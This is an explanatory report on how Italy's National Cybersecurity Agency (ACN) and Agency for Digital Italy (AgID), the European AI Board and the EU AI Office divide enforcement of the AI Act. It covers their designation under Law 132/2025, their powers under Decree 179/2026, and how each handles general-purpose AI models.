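# Italy's AI authorities, ACN and AgID, in the European AI Board and with the EU AI Office

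## Which Italian and European bodies apply the AI Act, and what does each do?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It applies directly in every member state, and each state must name national authorities to enforce it. Italy named two government agencies, the National Cybersecurity Agency (Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale, ACN) and the Agency for Digital Italy (Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale, AgID). ACN supervises AI systems on the Italian market and is the country's contact for the EU institutions. AgID approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems. Three financial regulators and the data protection authority have smaller roles. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models.

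### What the Act regulates and why enforcement is split

The Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software used in hiring, lending and policing. It also requires transparency for chatbots and AI-generated content, and imposes few or no duties on most other systems.

The EU took its method for regulating high-risk AI systems from product safety law. In a report on technical standards, AgID (2026) traces the method to the New Legislative Framework, which already covers machinery, medical devices and toys. Legislation sets the essential requirements, and technical standards give the details. The maker must show that the product conforms, in some cases with a certificate from an outside organisation called a notified body. National market surveillance authorities check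 products once they are on sale.

The Act also regulates AI models, and much of the division of labour depends on the difference between a model and a system. For example, a firm in Milan might sell software that ranks job applicants, built on a large language model licensed from an American developer. The software is a high-risk AI system. The language model is a general-purpose AI model, which may also be used in thousands of other products across Europe. ACN would check the firm's software, while the AI Office would oversee the developer's compliance with its duties for the model.

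National authorities close to the firms they inspect already handled market surveillance of products, and the Act left them in charge of it for most AI systems. The legislators gave enforcement of the rules on AI models to the Commission because few companies make models, each model reaches all 27 countries at once, and the expertise needed to examine one is scarce. This also spares developers 27 separate investigations of the same model.

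The Act has already been amended once, by the Digital Omnibus on AI. La Porta (2026) dates this regulation to 8 July 2026 and its entry into force to 27 July. In *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*, Fabi (2026) explained to businesses that transparency duties started to apply on 2 August 2026 but the high-risk rules were postponed to 2027, a change that matters a good deal for the Italian authorities.

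### The AI Office and the AI Board

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in early 2024, rather than a separate agency. It supervises general-purpose AI models, and the Commission can fine their developers, demand information from them and evaluate the models. The Office also supervises certain AI systems, chiefly those that a developer builds on its own model. It helps to draft guidelines and codes of practice, and serves as the AI Board's secretariat.

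The European Artificial Intelligence Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and national governments and issues opinions and recommendations. It also lets national authorities compare their interpretations of the Act, so that the same system is not lawful in one member state and unlawful in another. The Board cannot investigate or fine companies. Each state chooses its own representative, and a national authority does not get the seat automatically.

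### ACN and AgID as institutions

Both Italian agencies had other duties before they became AI regulators. The government created ACN in June 2021 by Decree-Law 82/2021, which Parliament converted into law that August, and gave it cybersecurity tasks previously handled by several other offices. ACN runs the national team that responds to computer security incidents. It also enforces the EU's network security rules on essential services, so it already had some experience inspecting and penalising companies before it took on AI Act duties. The prime minister directs overall cybersecurity policy, and appoints and can remove the agency's director general.

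AgID is older than ACN, dating from Decree-Law 83/2012 of June 2012. It mainly works to digitise the public administration, setting technical rules for public digital services and supervising the companies that provide digital identities and certified electronic signatures. This supervision resembles its new task under the AI Act, since both involve vetting private organisations whose assurances others rely on. The prime minister, or a minister acting by delegation, sets AgID's direction and supervises it. Both agencies therefore answer to the head of government, whereas the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, is independent.

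### What Article 20 of Law 132/2025 gives each agency

Italy chose its AI authorities in Law 132/2025, the national AI law. The Gazzetta Ufficiale, the official journal, published it on 25 September 2025 as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) ("provisions and delegations to the government on artificial intelligence"). As the title suggests, much of the law states principles or authorises the government to legislate later. Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025), a law firm's memorandum to clients, pointed out that the law adds no obligations for companies beyond those of the AI Act.

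Article 20 designates AgID and ACN as the "national authorities for artificial intelligence". AgID is the notifying authority. It sets the procedures for assessing, accrediting and monitoring the bodies that check whether AI systems conform to the law, and it is responsible for promoting AI innovation in general. ACN is the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact with the EU institutions. Its supervisory role expressly includes inspections and penalties, and it also promotes AI as it relates to cybersecurity.

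The two agencies share one job, running regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where firms can develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. Article 20 also sets up a coordination committee in the prime minister's office. Its members are the agencies' two directors general and the head of the government's digital transformation department, and the financial regulators join when a matter concerns them. The article does not change the existing powers of the Garante or of AGCOM, the communications regulator, which coordinates enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act in Italy.

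Article 20 allows ACN to inspect and punish, but does not specify how an inspection starts, which measures may follow, or how large a fine may be. Article 24 delegated the task of setting these rules to the government.

### What Decree 179/2026 adds

The government used the delegation to draft two decrees in parallel, as the Garante Privacy (2026) noted in its opinion on one of them. The draft on the authorities' powers became Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, published in Gazzetta Ufficiale no. 234 the next day.

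Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, a legal commentary on the final decree, places the agencies' powers in Articles 4 to 16, with AgID's in Article 13 and ACN's in Articles 5, 6 and 14 to 16. The Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) gives a fuller account, but of the draft that the government sent to Parliament on 3 July 2026, which it reproduces with an explanatory report. The draft had 51 articles and the final decree has 54, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026). The articles on the agencies' powers have the same numbers in both versions, which suggests that the additions come later in the text. The wording of those articles may still have changed, and the final numbering of the penalty articles, 19 to 25 in the draft, is less certain.

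**AgID and the notified bodies.** Under Article 13 of the July draft, AgID writes the procedures by which an organisation applies to become a notified body, assesses the applicant and notifies it to the Commission. It then audits the body regularly and whenever there is a special reason. If it finds a failing, it must hear the body's side before it can limit, suspend or withdraw the designation. The notified bodies pay for these checks, and AgID may use the national accreditation body for the technical work. AgID can also fine notified bodies, for instance for a lack of independence or for careless assessments. The AI Act caps fines for breaches of a notified body's obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

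The role is narrow because the Act requires an outside certificate mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside products that already need one, such as many medical devices. Makers of most other high-risk systems, including the applicant-ranking software in the example above, assess their own systems. AgID has no part in those assessments, and ACN will normally deal with such a system only once it is on sale or in use.

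ACN can open a procedure under Article 16 of the draft after a report of a serious incident, a complaint that is not plainly unfounded, a referral from another authority, or a check that ACN starts itself. It then has the powers of the AI Act and of the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. It can require documents and inspect remotely or on site, with or without warning. It can order a company to correct a system, restrict it or take it off the market. It may also act where a provider has wrongly classed its system as not high-risk, or where a system meets every formal requirement but still endangers people.

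Under Article 14, providers enter high-risk systems in a national register that ACN keeps if the systems serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity.

The draft decree left the details of how ACN exercises its inspection powers to a further regulation, which the prime minister adopts on ACN's proposal. ACN's director general also has to issue a separate decree on handling complaints. In the technical report on the June version, the Governo italiano (2026) wrote that the authorities would carry out their tasks with their existing staff and funds. That is a real constraint on ACN, which takes on supervision of AI across most of the economy.

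Article 99 of the AI Act sets maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority or a notified body. The higher of the two figures applies, except for small firms, which face the lower. The July draft graded fines within these limits and halved them for individuals. For minor breaches, an authority could instead order the offender to stop and not repeat the conduct or, once the breach had ended, issue a public statement naming the offender. A company that ignored such an order would face a fine up to a third higher than the one for the original breach, still within the maximum.

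The AI Act requires each member state to choose one authority as its single point of contact for the public, other member states and the EU institutions. Article 6 of the draft requires ACN, as Italy's contact point, to publish its contact details on its website, and the Commission includes them in a list for the whole Union. The role is for communication and gives ACN no authority over AgID or the other bodies. Under Articles 7 and 13, AgID works directly with the Commission and with notifying authorities in other countries.

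ACN's general remit also overlaps with those of the ministries and agencies that supervise ordinary products. Some products, such as machines with an AI component, fall under both the AI Act and older safety law. Article 8 of the draft has ACN and the product's usual authority supervise these jointly. If the two disagree about jurisdiction, the Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy calls them to a technical meeting.

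### The shares of the financial regulators and the Garante

Four other bodies are market surveillance authorities in their own fields. Studio Cataldi describes the Bank of Italy, CONSOB (the securities regulator) and IVASS (the insurance regulator) as having full jurisdiction over high-risk AI in banking, finance and insurance. The draft's explanatory report is more precise and gives them a narrower role, covering only two entries in Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and only where a financial institution is involved. The Bank of Italy oversees systems used to assess people's creditworthiness, and IVASS oversees those used to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. CONSOB has no category of its own on the present list, but would gain work if the EU added a high-risk use in investment services.

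ACN remains responsible for everything else a bank does with AI. If a bank screens job applicants with the Milanese firm's software, the system is high-risk but unrelated to credit, so ACN is the competent authority under the draft's wording. ACN is also competent for the bank's customer chatbot, though the draft calls for ACN and the financial regulators to cooperate on systems that are not high-risk.

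Article 74(8) of the AI Act reserves certain sensitive uses for data protection authorities or bodies with comparable independence. In Italy, the Garante therefore supervises high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. This includes biometric systems, such as face recognition, when they serve those purposes. ACN would supervise a face recognition system in a shop under the AI Act. The Garante also keeps its ordinary powers over personal data, so one system may have to satisfy both authorities.

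| Body | Role under the AI Act | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Supervises general-purpose AI models and some systems built on them; secretariat of the AI Board | AI Act, Arts. 64, 75, 88, 89 |
| AI Board | Advises the Commission and member states; coordinates national practice | AI Act, Arts. 65, 66 |
| ACN | General market surveillance authority; single point of contact | Law 132/2025, Art. 20; Decree 179/2026, Arts. 5, 6, 14–16 |
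| AgID | Notifying authority | Law 132/2025, Art. 20; Decree 179/2026, Art. 13 |
| Bank of Italy | Market surveillance of credit-scoring systems at financial institutions | AI Act, Art. 74(6); Decree 179/2026, Arts. 5, 17 |
| IVASS | Market surveillance of life and health insurance pricing systems | AI Act, Art. 74(6); Decree 179/2026, Arts. 5, 17 |
| CONSOB | Market surveillance authority for securities; no high-risk category at present | AI Act, Art. 74(6); Decree 179/2026, Arts. 5, 17 |
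| Garante | Market surveillance of high-risk systems in policing, borders, justice and elections | AI Act, Art. 74(8) |

### When the agencies gained their roles and their powers

The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. Italy designated ACN and AgID about ten weeks late, on 10 October 2025, when Law 132/2025 came into force. Their detailed powers date from 23 October 2026, when Decree 179/2026 took effect.

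For just over a year, Italy had designated authorities with a general responsibility but no national rules on procedure and fines. The Act's bans already applied during that time, and the transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026. It is hard to see what legal basis ACN would have had for fining a company that broke either before the decree. The delay mattered less for high-risk systems, because the EU had postponed those rules to 2027. Until they apply, the financial regulators and the Garante have little to enforce as market surveillance authorities, and AgID is mostly preparing notified bodies.

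## Who speaks for Italy on the European AI Board?

Italy has one representative and one vote on the AI Board. Article 20 of Law 132/2025, which made ACN and AgID the national AI authorities, does not assign the seat to either. Both agencies attended the Board's first meeting, in September 2024. Their places are clearer in the Board's two standing sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities, which fits ACN's role, and one for notifying authorities, which fits AgID's.

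### How the Board works

Under Article 65 of the AI Act, each member state designates one representative for three years and can renew the term once. A representative who took the seat for the first meeting would finish a first term in 2027 and could serve until 2030.

The European Commission's *Article 65*, the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk, lets each state choose its representative but sets three conditions. The representative must have enough competence and power at home to contribute to the Board's work. He or she must be the state's single contact point for the Board and, where appropriate, for stakeholders. The representative must also be able to help the national authorities apply the Act consistently, and to collect data from them for that purpose. These conditions describe a coordinator, and the head of a single national AI regulator would meet them almost automatically.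 Italy has no such person because six bodies share the work.

One of the national representatives chairs the Board. Under the rules of procedure that the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) first adopted, the chair rotated every six months in the same order as the presidency of the Council of the EU, from Hungary to Poland and then Denmark. The states were supposed to agree on a lasting system by January 2026, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that their talks had stalled. The rotation continued with Cyprus and then Ireland. Jean Carberry was the chair in November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

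According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the Board endorsed new rules on 18 November 2026 that replace the rotating chair with one elected for a two-year term. The rules will first apply at the next meeting, expected in early March 2027. If the chair had kept rotating with the Council presidency, Italy's turn would have come in the first half of 2028. With elections, an Italian could become chair sooner or not at all.

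Several observers attend and may speak but cannot vote. They include the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Ukraine became an observer on 24 October 2025, according to *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025) by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Moldova followed in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. The AI Office prepares the agenda and attends without a vote.

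Under the 2024 rules, the Board should seek consensus. If nobody objects, the chair can declare that the members agree. Any member can insist on a formal vote, which requires a simple majority of the members, 14 of 27. The Board can also decide in writing between meetings. Members then have at least five working days to answer, and a member who does not answer counts as agreeing. The new rules may have changed some of these procedures. The Commission's summary describes only the change to the chair.

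Nearly all the Board's tasks under Article 66 involve advice or coordination. The Board can give opinions and recommendations, at the Commission's request or on its own initiative, on anything that concerns the application of the Act, such as the Commission's guidelines, technical standards or changes to the list of high-risk uses. Neither binds national authorities, so ACN could lawfully depart from a Board opinion in one of its own cases. The Board's closest task to making a formal decision is assessing, alongside the Commission, whether voluntary codes of practice are adequate, which it has done for the code on general-purpose AI and another on labelling AI-generated content.

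A member state that gives advice early through the Board can still influence a text before companies have to work with it. According to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), the second draft of the labelling code, which the Board discussed in March 2026, incorporated contributions that member states had submitted through the Board.

### Who holds Italy's seat

The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the meeting of 10 September 2024 has two entries for Italy, the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency. Law 132/2025 designated them as AI authorities only a year later. Italy could send them before then because the Act lets a state send whom it chooses, and the deadline for designating authorities was still eleven months away. Most other states sent a ministry, in some cases with a diplomat from their mission to the EU. Italy, like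 Denmark, Portugal and Romania, sent only agencies or authorities.

The list does not show which of the two Italian agencies held the seat. AgID comes first, but that is very weak evidence that it did. A state may appoint an alternate, who votes when the representative is away, and may bring national experts, who have no vote. The AI Office can limit a delegation to two people at a physical meeting, and the normal limit is four at an online or hybrid one. At least one member of the delegation must be the representative or the alternate. If the Board already applied these rules on the day it adopted them, AgID or ACN, or both, supplied the representative or the alternate.

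The list gives institutions because the AI Office may add people's names only with their consent. The minutes of March 2025 record Italy's presence only with the country code "IT". Neither document gives the representative's name or office. However, the Board's rules require its members' names to appear in the European Commission's public register of expert groups. The Commission's page on the Board also refers readers to the register for the agendas, participants and minutes. Readers can therefore check the register for the name of Italy's representative and for evidence of whether AgID and ACN have kept attending together.

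Italian law does not settle the matter either. ACN is the single point of contact, but that does not necessarily give it the seat on the Board, because the AI Act uses similar terms for two different roles. The "single point of contact" under Article 70 is a national authority, while the "single contact point" under Article 65 is the Board representative. A government can give both roles to the same body, and there are practical reasons to do so, but the Act does not require it.

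The implementing decree also seems to leave the choice open. The *Relazione tecnica*, the government's technical report on the June 2026 draft, goes through the articles on the national authorities one by one, covering AgID's designation, the market surveillance authorities, the contact point, cooperation among the bodies, guidelines and the Coordination Committee. It does not mention the Board seat under any of them. The final wording of Decree 179/2026 may differ. If it does not, the appointment is an administrative decision that the government can change without amending any law.

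### ACN and AgID in the sub-groups

Sub-groups do much of the Board's detailed work. The AI Office chairs them, and they report to the Board. Article 65 requires two permanent sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities. The Board can create others for particular subjects.

The European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025) is the AI Office's letter of 28 July 2025 asking the national ambassadors to the EU for nominations to the two permanent groups. For the market surveillance group, the Office wanted one technical-level representative and a substitute from the authority that serves as the state's single point of contact, which in Italy is ACN. For the other group, it wanted a representative and a substitute from the notifying authority, which in Italy is AgID. Being the single point of contact therefore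 decides who attends the market surveillance group, but not who sits on the Board.

Italy had not designated its authorities when the deadline for nominations passed on 15 September 2025. The AI Office had advised states in that position to nominate people provisionally from the authorities they expected to designate, so Italy could have nominated people from ACN and AgID on time. The letter does not show whom Italy nominated.

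The market surveillance group also serves as the Act's administrative cooperation group (ADCO), the EU's usual forum for authorities that enforce a particular product law. As the ADCO, it works independently of the Board and can adopt its own recommendations. Its meetings are only for market surveillance authorities and the Commission. ACN could use it to compare cases with its counterparts and plan joint checks, which is probably more useful to an inspector than a high-level discussion at the Board.

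The AI Office asked for one representative per country, but Italy has five market surveillance authorities, counting the Garante and the three financial regulators. As the single representative, ACN would have to speak for all of them. An ACN official could hardly commit the independent Garante to a position on police face recognition without consulting it first. The draft decree calls for the national AI authorities and the financial regulators to coordinate with the Garante, but the government's summary includes no procedure for meetings in Brussels.

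The other sub-groups have dealt with prohibited practices, sandboxes, standards, medical devices, innovation and general-purpose AI. In a September 2025 letter, the AI Office also sought members for a group on transparency (European Commission, *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency*, 2025). States can send anyone with the right expertise, so Italy need not choose people from ACN or AgID. The health ministry might be a better choice for medical devices. Both agencies have a claim to represent Italy on sandboxes, because they jointly run Italy's sandboxes.

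### How Italy could form a single position

Italy has one vote but at least six interested bodies, so it needs a way to agree on a position, even outside formal votes. For example, when the sub-group on standards surveyed the member states about gaps in the technical standards, each national delegation had to consult authorities, standards experts, industry and researchers and then submit one consolidated answer.

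The Coordination Committee that Article 20(3) of Law 132/2025 created in the prime minister's office is the obvious place to agree on a position for the Board, since the heads of ACN and AgID both sit on it. Under the draft decree, the Committee can give common direction when the authorities draw up cooperation agreements or issue guidelines, and it sets priorities for the national sandbox. ACN and AgID must tell it about the agreements they conclude. The *Relazione tecnica* does not list instructing the Board representative among these tasks. It does not rule out the Committee agreeing on a position before a Board meeting, but it does not show that this happens. The Garante, moreover, is not a member of the Committee.

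Another body has almost the same name. The prime minister's office set up a 13-member "coordination committee" by a decree of 6 May 2026 to help update the national AI strategy (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026). Professor Gianluigi Greco coordinates it, and it will close by 31 January 2027 unless the government reactivates it. ACN and AgID have people only in its technical secretariat. The committee has no stated role in the Board's work.

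The May decree helps identify who could settle a disagreement between the agencies. According to the decree, Alessio Butti, an undersecretary in the prime minister's office, has exercised the prime minister's functions on AI since November 2022. He therefore has formal standing to set a national line on AI policy, although ACN answers to the prime minister on cybersecurity. Requests for nominations also pass through Italy's permanent representation in Brussels, the country's embassy to the EU.

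The Board's deadlines leave little time for any of this. Members normally receive documents seven days before a meeting, or three in urgent cases. In a written vote, silence counts as consent, which favours the text the AI Office has circulated. If ACN and AgID were still discussing that text at the deadline, Italy would be counted as approving it.

Staffing is the other constraint, and it affects AgID more than ACN. The government acknowledged in its technical report that AgID has persistent staff shortages and had asked several times for more people as its duties grew. It nevertheless concluded that AgID could absorb the new work because it resembles what the agency already does. AgID will keep all the fines it imposes, but this income is uncertain because the agency has yet to fine a notified body under the Act. ACN is better placed because its budget and workforce have grown since 2021,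 and it could reach 669 employees in 2026.

These figures cover everything the agencies do. When it discussed the two agencies' resources, the government set aside no posts or money for work in Brussels. The Board has met ten times in a little over two years, in addition to the sub-groups' work. The Commission pays travel costs only in exceptional cases, for one person per country. Regular attendance takes staff away from other tasks, particularly at AgID.

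### Why Italy's positions are hard to trace

Even complete attendance lists would not show what Italy argued for. The four-page minutes of the third meeting, held on 24 March 2025 (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025), cover a full day's discussion without attributing any opinion to a country. Several members wanted more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods. Several also asked for guidance on notifying authorities and notified bodies, which is AgID's field, and members said they had trouble finding technical experts.

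The minutes don't name the countries behind successful proposals either. One unnamed representative suggested a new sub-group to review the Board's rules of procedure, the subject that led to the elected chair in 2026, and the Board agreed. At the end of the meeting, another unnamed member asked how detailed the minutes should be. The members then agreed that anyone who wants a position recorded must ask for this explicitly while speaking. The absence of Italy's name is therefore not evidence that its representative was silent. There are also no voting figures, because the Board took its decisions that day by consensus.

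Reports on more recent meetings have the same limits. *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026), by Virginia Caimmi in The Watcher Post, covers the ninth meeting, on 17 September 2026. The Commission briefed members on its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI, which includes facilities for testing the cyber capabilities of the most advanced AI systems. ACN has an unusually direct interest in this because it is a cybersecurity agency that also supervises AI. The Board also discussed cooperation in market surveillance and a possible scheme to second staff from market surveillance authorities to the EDPS. The agenda also included the structures for checking AI systems before they go on sale, which concern AgID. The article does not report what any individual state said.

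At the tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, member states described their experience of applying the Act, including their work on sandboxes, market surveillance and prohibited practices. Italy's decree on the authorities' powers had taken effect less than four weeks earlier, but the Commission's published summary does not list the states that spoke.

### What Portugal publishes

Portugal at least makes it easy to find out who attends. A government web page, *Regulation* (2025), lists the bodies that represent the country at each level. ARTE, the agency for the state's digital transformation, holds the Board seat and also attends the steering group on general-purpose AI. The innovation agency ANI covers sandboxes and innovation, and the standards institute IPQ covers standards. The communications regulator and the national cybersecurity centre share the group on prohibited practices, and two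 health bodies, Infarmed and SPMS, share the group on medical devices.

Portugal has also divided the work among more than one or two bodies, as Italy may need to do. The page doesn't name a Portuguese body for the two permanent sub-groups, and it lists institutions but not individuals or the positions they take. But a similar Italian page would show whether ACN or AgID holds the Board seat, and which other bodies Italy sends to Brussels.

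## What can ACN and AgID do about general-purpose AI, and what is left to the AI Office?

Neither Italian agency can investigate or fine a developer over a general-purpose AI model. Article 88 of the AI Act gives that power to the European Commission alone, which acts through the AI Office. ACN can ask the Office to provide information about a model or act against its developer. ACN also supervises most products that other companies build on such models, but since August 2026 the AI Office alone has been responsible for most systems that developers build on their own models, including general chatbots. AgID has almost no role in these matters.

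### How the Commission enforces the rules on models

Chapter V of the AI Act requires model developers to document their models, give companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The rules are lighter for some open-source models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

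A case can start with the AI Office's own monitoring, a complaint from a company that builds on the model, or an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, contains the articles that govern the next steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, or if the AI Office suspects a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It must consult the AI Board first and can request access to the model, including the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

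Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include withholding information, refusing access to the model and ignoring a measure that the Commission requested. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. Recalling a model from the EU market would probably harm a large developer more than the fine.

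### Which systems the Digital Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The original Article 75 already let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the model, but this power was not exclusive, so ACN could have claimed the same case. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the power exclusive and extended it to more cases. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The new powers start on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

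The AI Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems made by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model. A model developer therefore cannot change its supervisor by having a subsidiary make a chatbot. The Office is also the only supervisor of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, whoever made the underlying model.

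Some systems stay with national authorities even when a developer builds them on its own model:

- AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machines and medical devices
- high-risk systems in critical infrastructure
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions themselves provide.

In Italy, ACN still supervises AI systems used in infrastructure, and it shares supervision of AI systems in products with the authorities that normally oversee those products. The Garante and the financial regulators still supervise the other excepted systems. These exceptions do not cover AI systems inside the very large platforms.

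The last exception is badly drafted. Read literally, it applies only to systems covered by Article 74(6), which concerns financial institutions alone. The legislators presumably meant that limit to apply only to financial institutions, since otherwise the words about police and border authorities would have no effect.

ACN also continues to supervise companies that only use an AI system. The AI Office's exclusive power covers the provider, and a user (a "deployer" in the Act) only if it belongs to the provider's group. If an Italian employer uses an American developer's assistant to screen applicants, ACN therefore supervises the employer and the AI Office supervises the developer.

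For now, the cases that fall to the AI Office instead of ACN mostly concern banned practices and transparency, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. One ban took effect only days ago, on 2 December 2026. It prohibits providers from offering systems made to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material because their makers did not take reasonable precautions. The AI Office acts against a model developer whose own assistant does this, while ACN handles the case if a small Italian firm sells a "nudification" app built on somebody else's model.

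The AI Office has stronger powers over these systems than over models. It can enter and seal business premises, and it can fine a provider up to 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to make a company cooperate. The money goes to the EU budget.

### What ACN can ask for

ACN's most useful right may be the one in Article 75(3). If ACN cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because, despite all appropriate efforts, it cannot get information about the underlying model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request for that information. The Office must reply within 30 days, but it only has to supply what it considers relevant to whether the system complies.

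Article 75(2) covers general-purpose systems that customers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, such as an assistant that an employer could use to rank job applicants. If ACN has sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the rules, it must cooperate with the AI Office on an evaluation and inform the Board and the other national authorities. After the Omnibus, this mainly matters for assistants that one company builds on another's model, because the AI Office has sole charge of those that a company builds on its own model.

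Article 75(2a), added by the Omnibus, lets ACN formally request action from the AI Office on systems that the Office alone supervises. ACN must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and give well-founded reasons for its suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If it opens a case, it reports major developments to the national single point of contact. Every Italian market surveillance authority must send its requests through that contact point, so a request from the Garante or the Bank of Italy would pass through ACN.

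ACN's weakest right is to ask the Commission, under Article 88(2), to use its powers over the developer of a general-purpose AI model if that is necessary and proportionate for ACN's work. The article sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to explain a refusal.

ACN can make little use of two of these rights, those under Articles 75(2) and 75(3), before 2 December 2027. Both depend on a high-risk use or system, and the postponed high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit apply only from that date. Until then, ACN will have to rely on Articles 75(2a) and 88(2).

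### What the AI Office can ask of ACN

Under Article 75(1b), national authorities must in turn help the AI Office when it supervises systems, though the Office still takes the decision. At the Office's request, ACN can carry out an inspection in Italy on its behalf, using ACN's powers under Italian law. If a company obstructs the Office's own inspectors, the national authority must assist them, with the police if necessary. ACN can also lend experts to an investigation if it agrees.

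In return, the Office must warn ACN before restricting or withdrawing a system on the Italian market. A provider under the Office's supervision reports serious incidents with a high-risk system to the Office, which passes the information to the authority where the provider or its legal representative is located. If the representative is in Dublin, the Irish authority receives the information, even if the harm occurred in Italy. The article does not, however, require the Office to send ACN a copy.

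### How Italian law reserves the AI Office's powers

Article 5 of the Italian government's June 2026 draft decree, *Schema di decreto legislativo*, names the national market surveillance authorities "without prejudice" to the AI Office's powers under Articles 75, 88 and 89 of the AI Act. The same reservation appears in the explanatory report that the Italian Senate published in July. The wording may differ in the final decree.

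A change would make little difference, because the AI Act prevails over a conflicting national decree. The Commission would have sole power over models even if Italian law did not say so. For the same reason, it does not matter that the draft leaves out Articles 90 to 94, which contain most of the Commission's actual powers.

Without the clause, a reader could conclude that ACN supervises the providers of general-purpose models, because Article 2 of the draft applies the decree to everyone the AI Act covers, and the explanatory report includes those providers. The government sent the draft to Parliament five days before the EU adopted the Omnibus, but the clause refers to Article 75 by number, so it did not need rewriting.

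### One example in four versions

The applicant-ranking software from Milan shows how the division works. The table gives the position once the high-risk rules apply.

| Case | Who acts | Main legal basis in the AI Act | What ACN may ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Milan firm's hiring tool, built on another company's model | ACN | Arts. 70, 74 and 79 | Information about the model, within 30 days (Art. 75(3)) |
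| An assistant from the model's own developer | AI Office | Art. 75(1)(a) | An assessment, with an answer within four months (Art. 75(2a)) |
| A bank's own credit-scoring system | Bank of Italy | Art. 74(6) | Nothing on its own account |
| A suspected breach of the model rules | Commission, through the AI Office | Arts. 88(1), 91–93 and 101 | Use of the Commission's powers, with no deadline (Art. 88(2)) |

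Suppose a rejected applicant complains that the Milan firm's tool marks down women. ACN asks the firm for its documentation and test data. The firm can explain its own software but may know little about how the American developer trained the model. ACN tries to get the missing information from the two companies and, if that fails, asks the AI Office for help. Whatever the AI Office answers, ACN decides the firm's case. It can order the firm to correct the tool or take it off the market even if the bias comes from the model, because the firm is responsible for the product it sells.

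If the developer sells its own assistant with a hiring function, the same complaint goes to the AI Office in Brussels. ACN can send the Office a request with the evidence it has, but it cannot order the developer to change the assistant. ACN can still examine how an Italian employer uses the assistant. An employer that turned a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on all of a provider's duties.

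Which authority supervises a bank's credit-scoring system depends on who provides it. A bank that develops its own system answers to the Bank of Italy, even if it also developed the model. If a model developer builds the system and sells it to the bank, the exception for financial institutions doesn't apply, because the developer isn't one. The AI Office would supervise the developer, and the Bank of Italy would supervise the bank's use of the system. ACN would only forward a request for action from the Bank of Italy.

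In the fourth version, the American developer refuses to give the Milan firm the technical information that the Act requires. ACN cannot pursue this because it is a breach of the model rules, but the firm, as a "downstream provider", can complain directly to the AI Office under Article 89(2). ACN might add its own request if the missing information was holding up an investigation.

### Why AgID has almost no part

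The Act does not require general-purpose AI models to be certified, so no Italian notified body will assess them under the Act, and AgID will have no such assessments to supervise.

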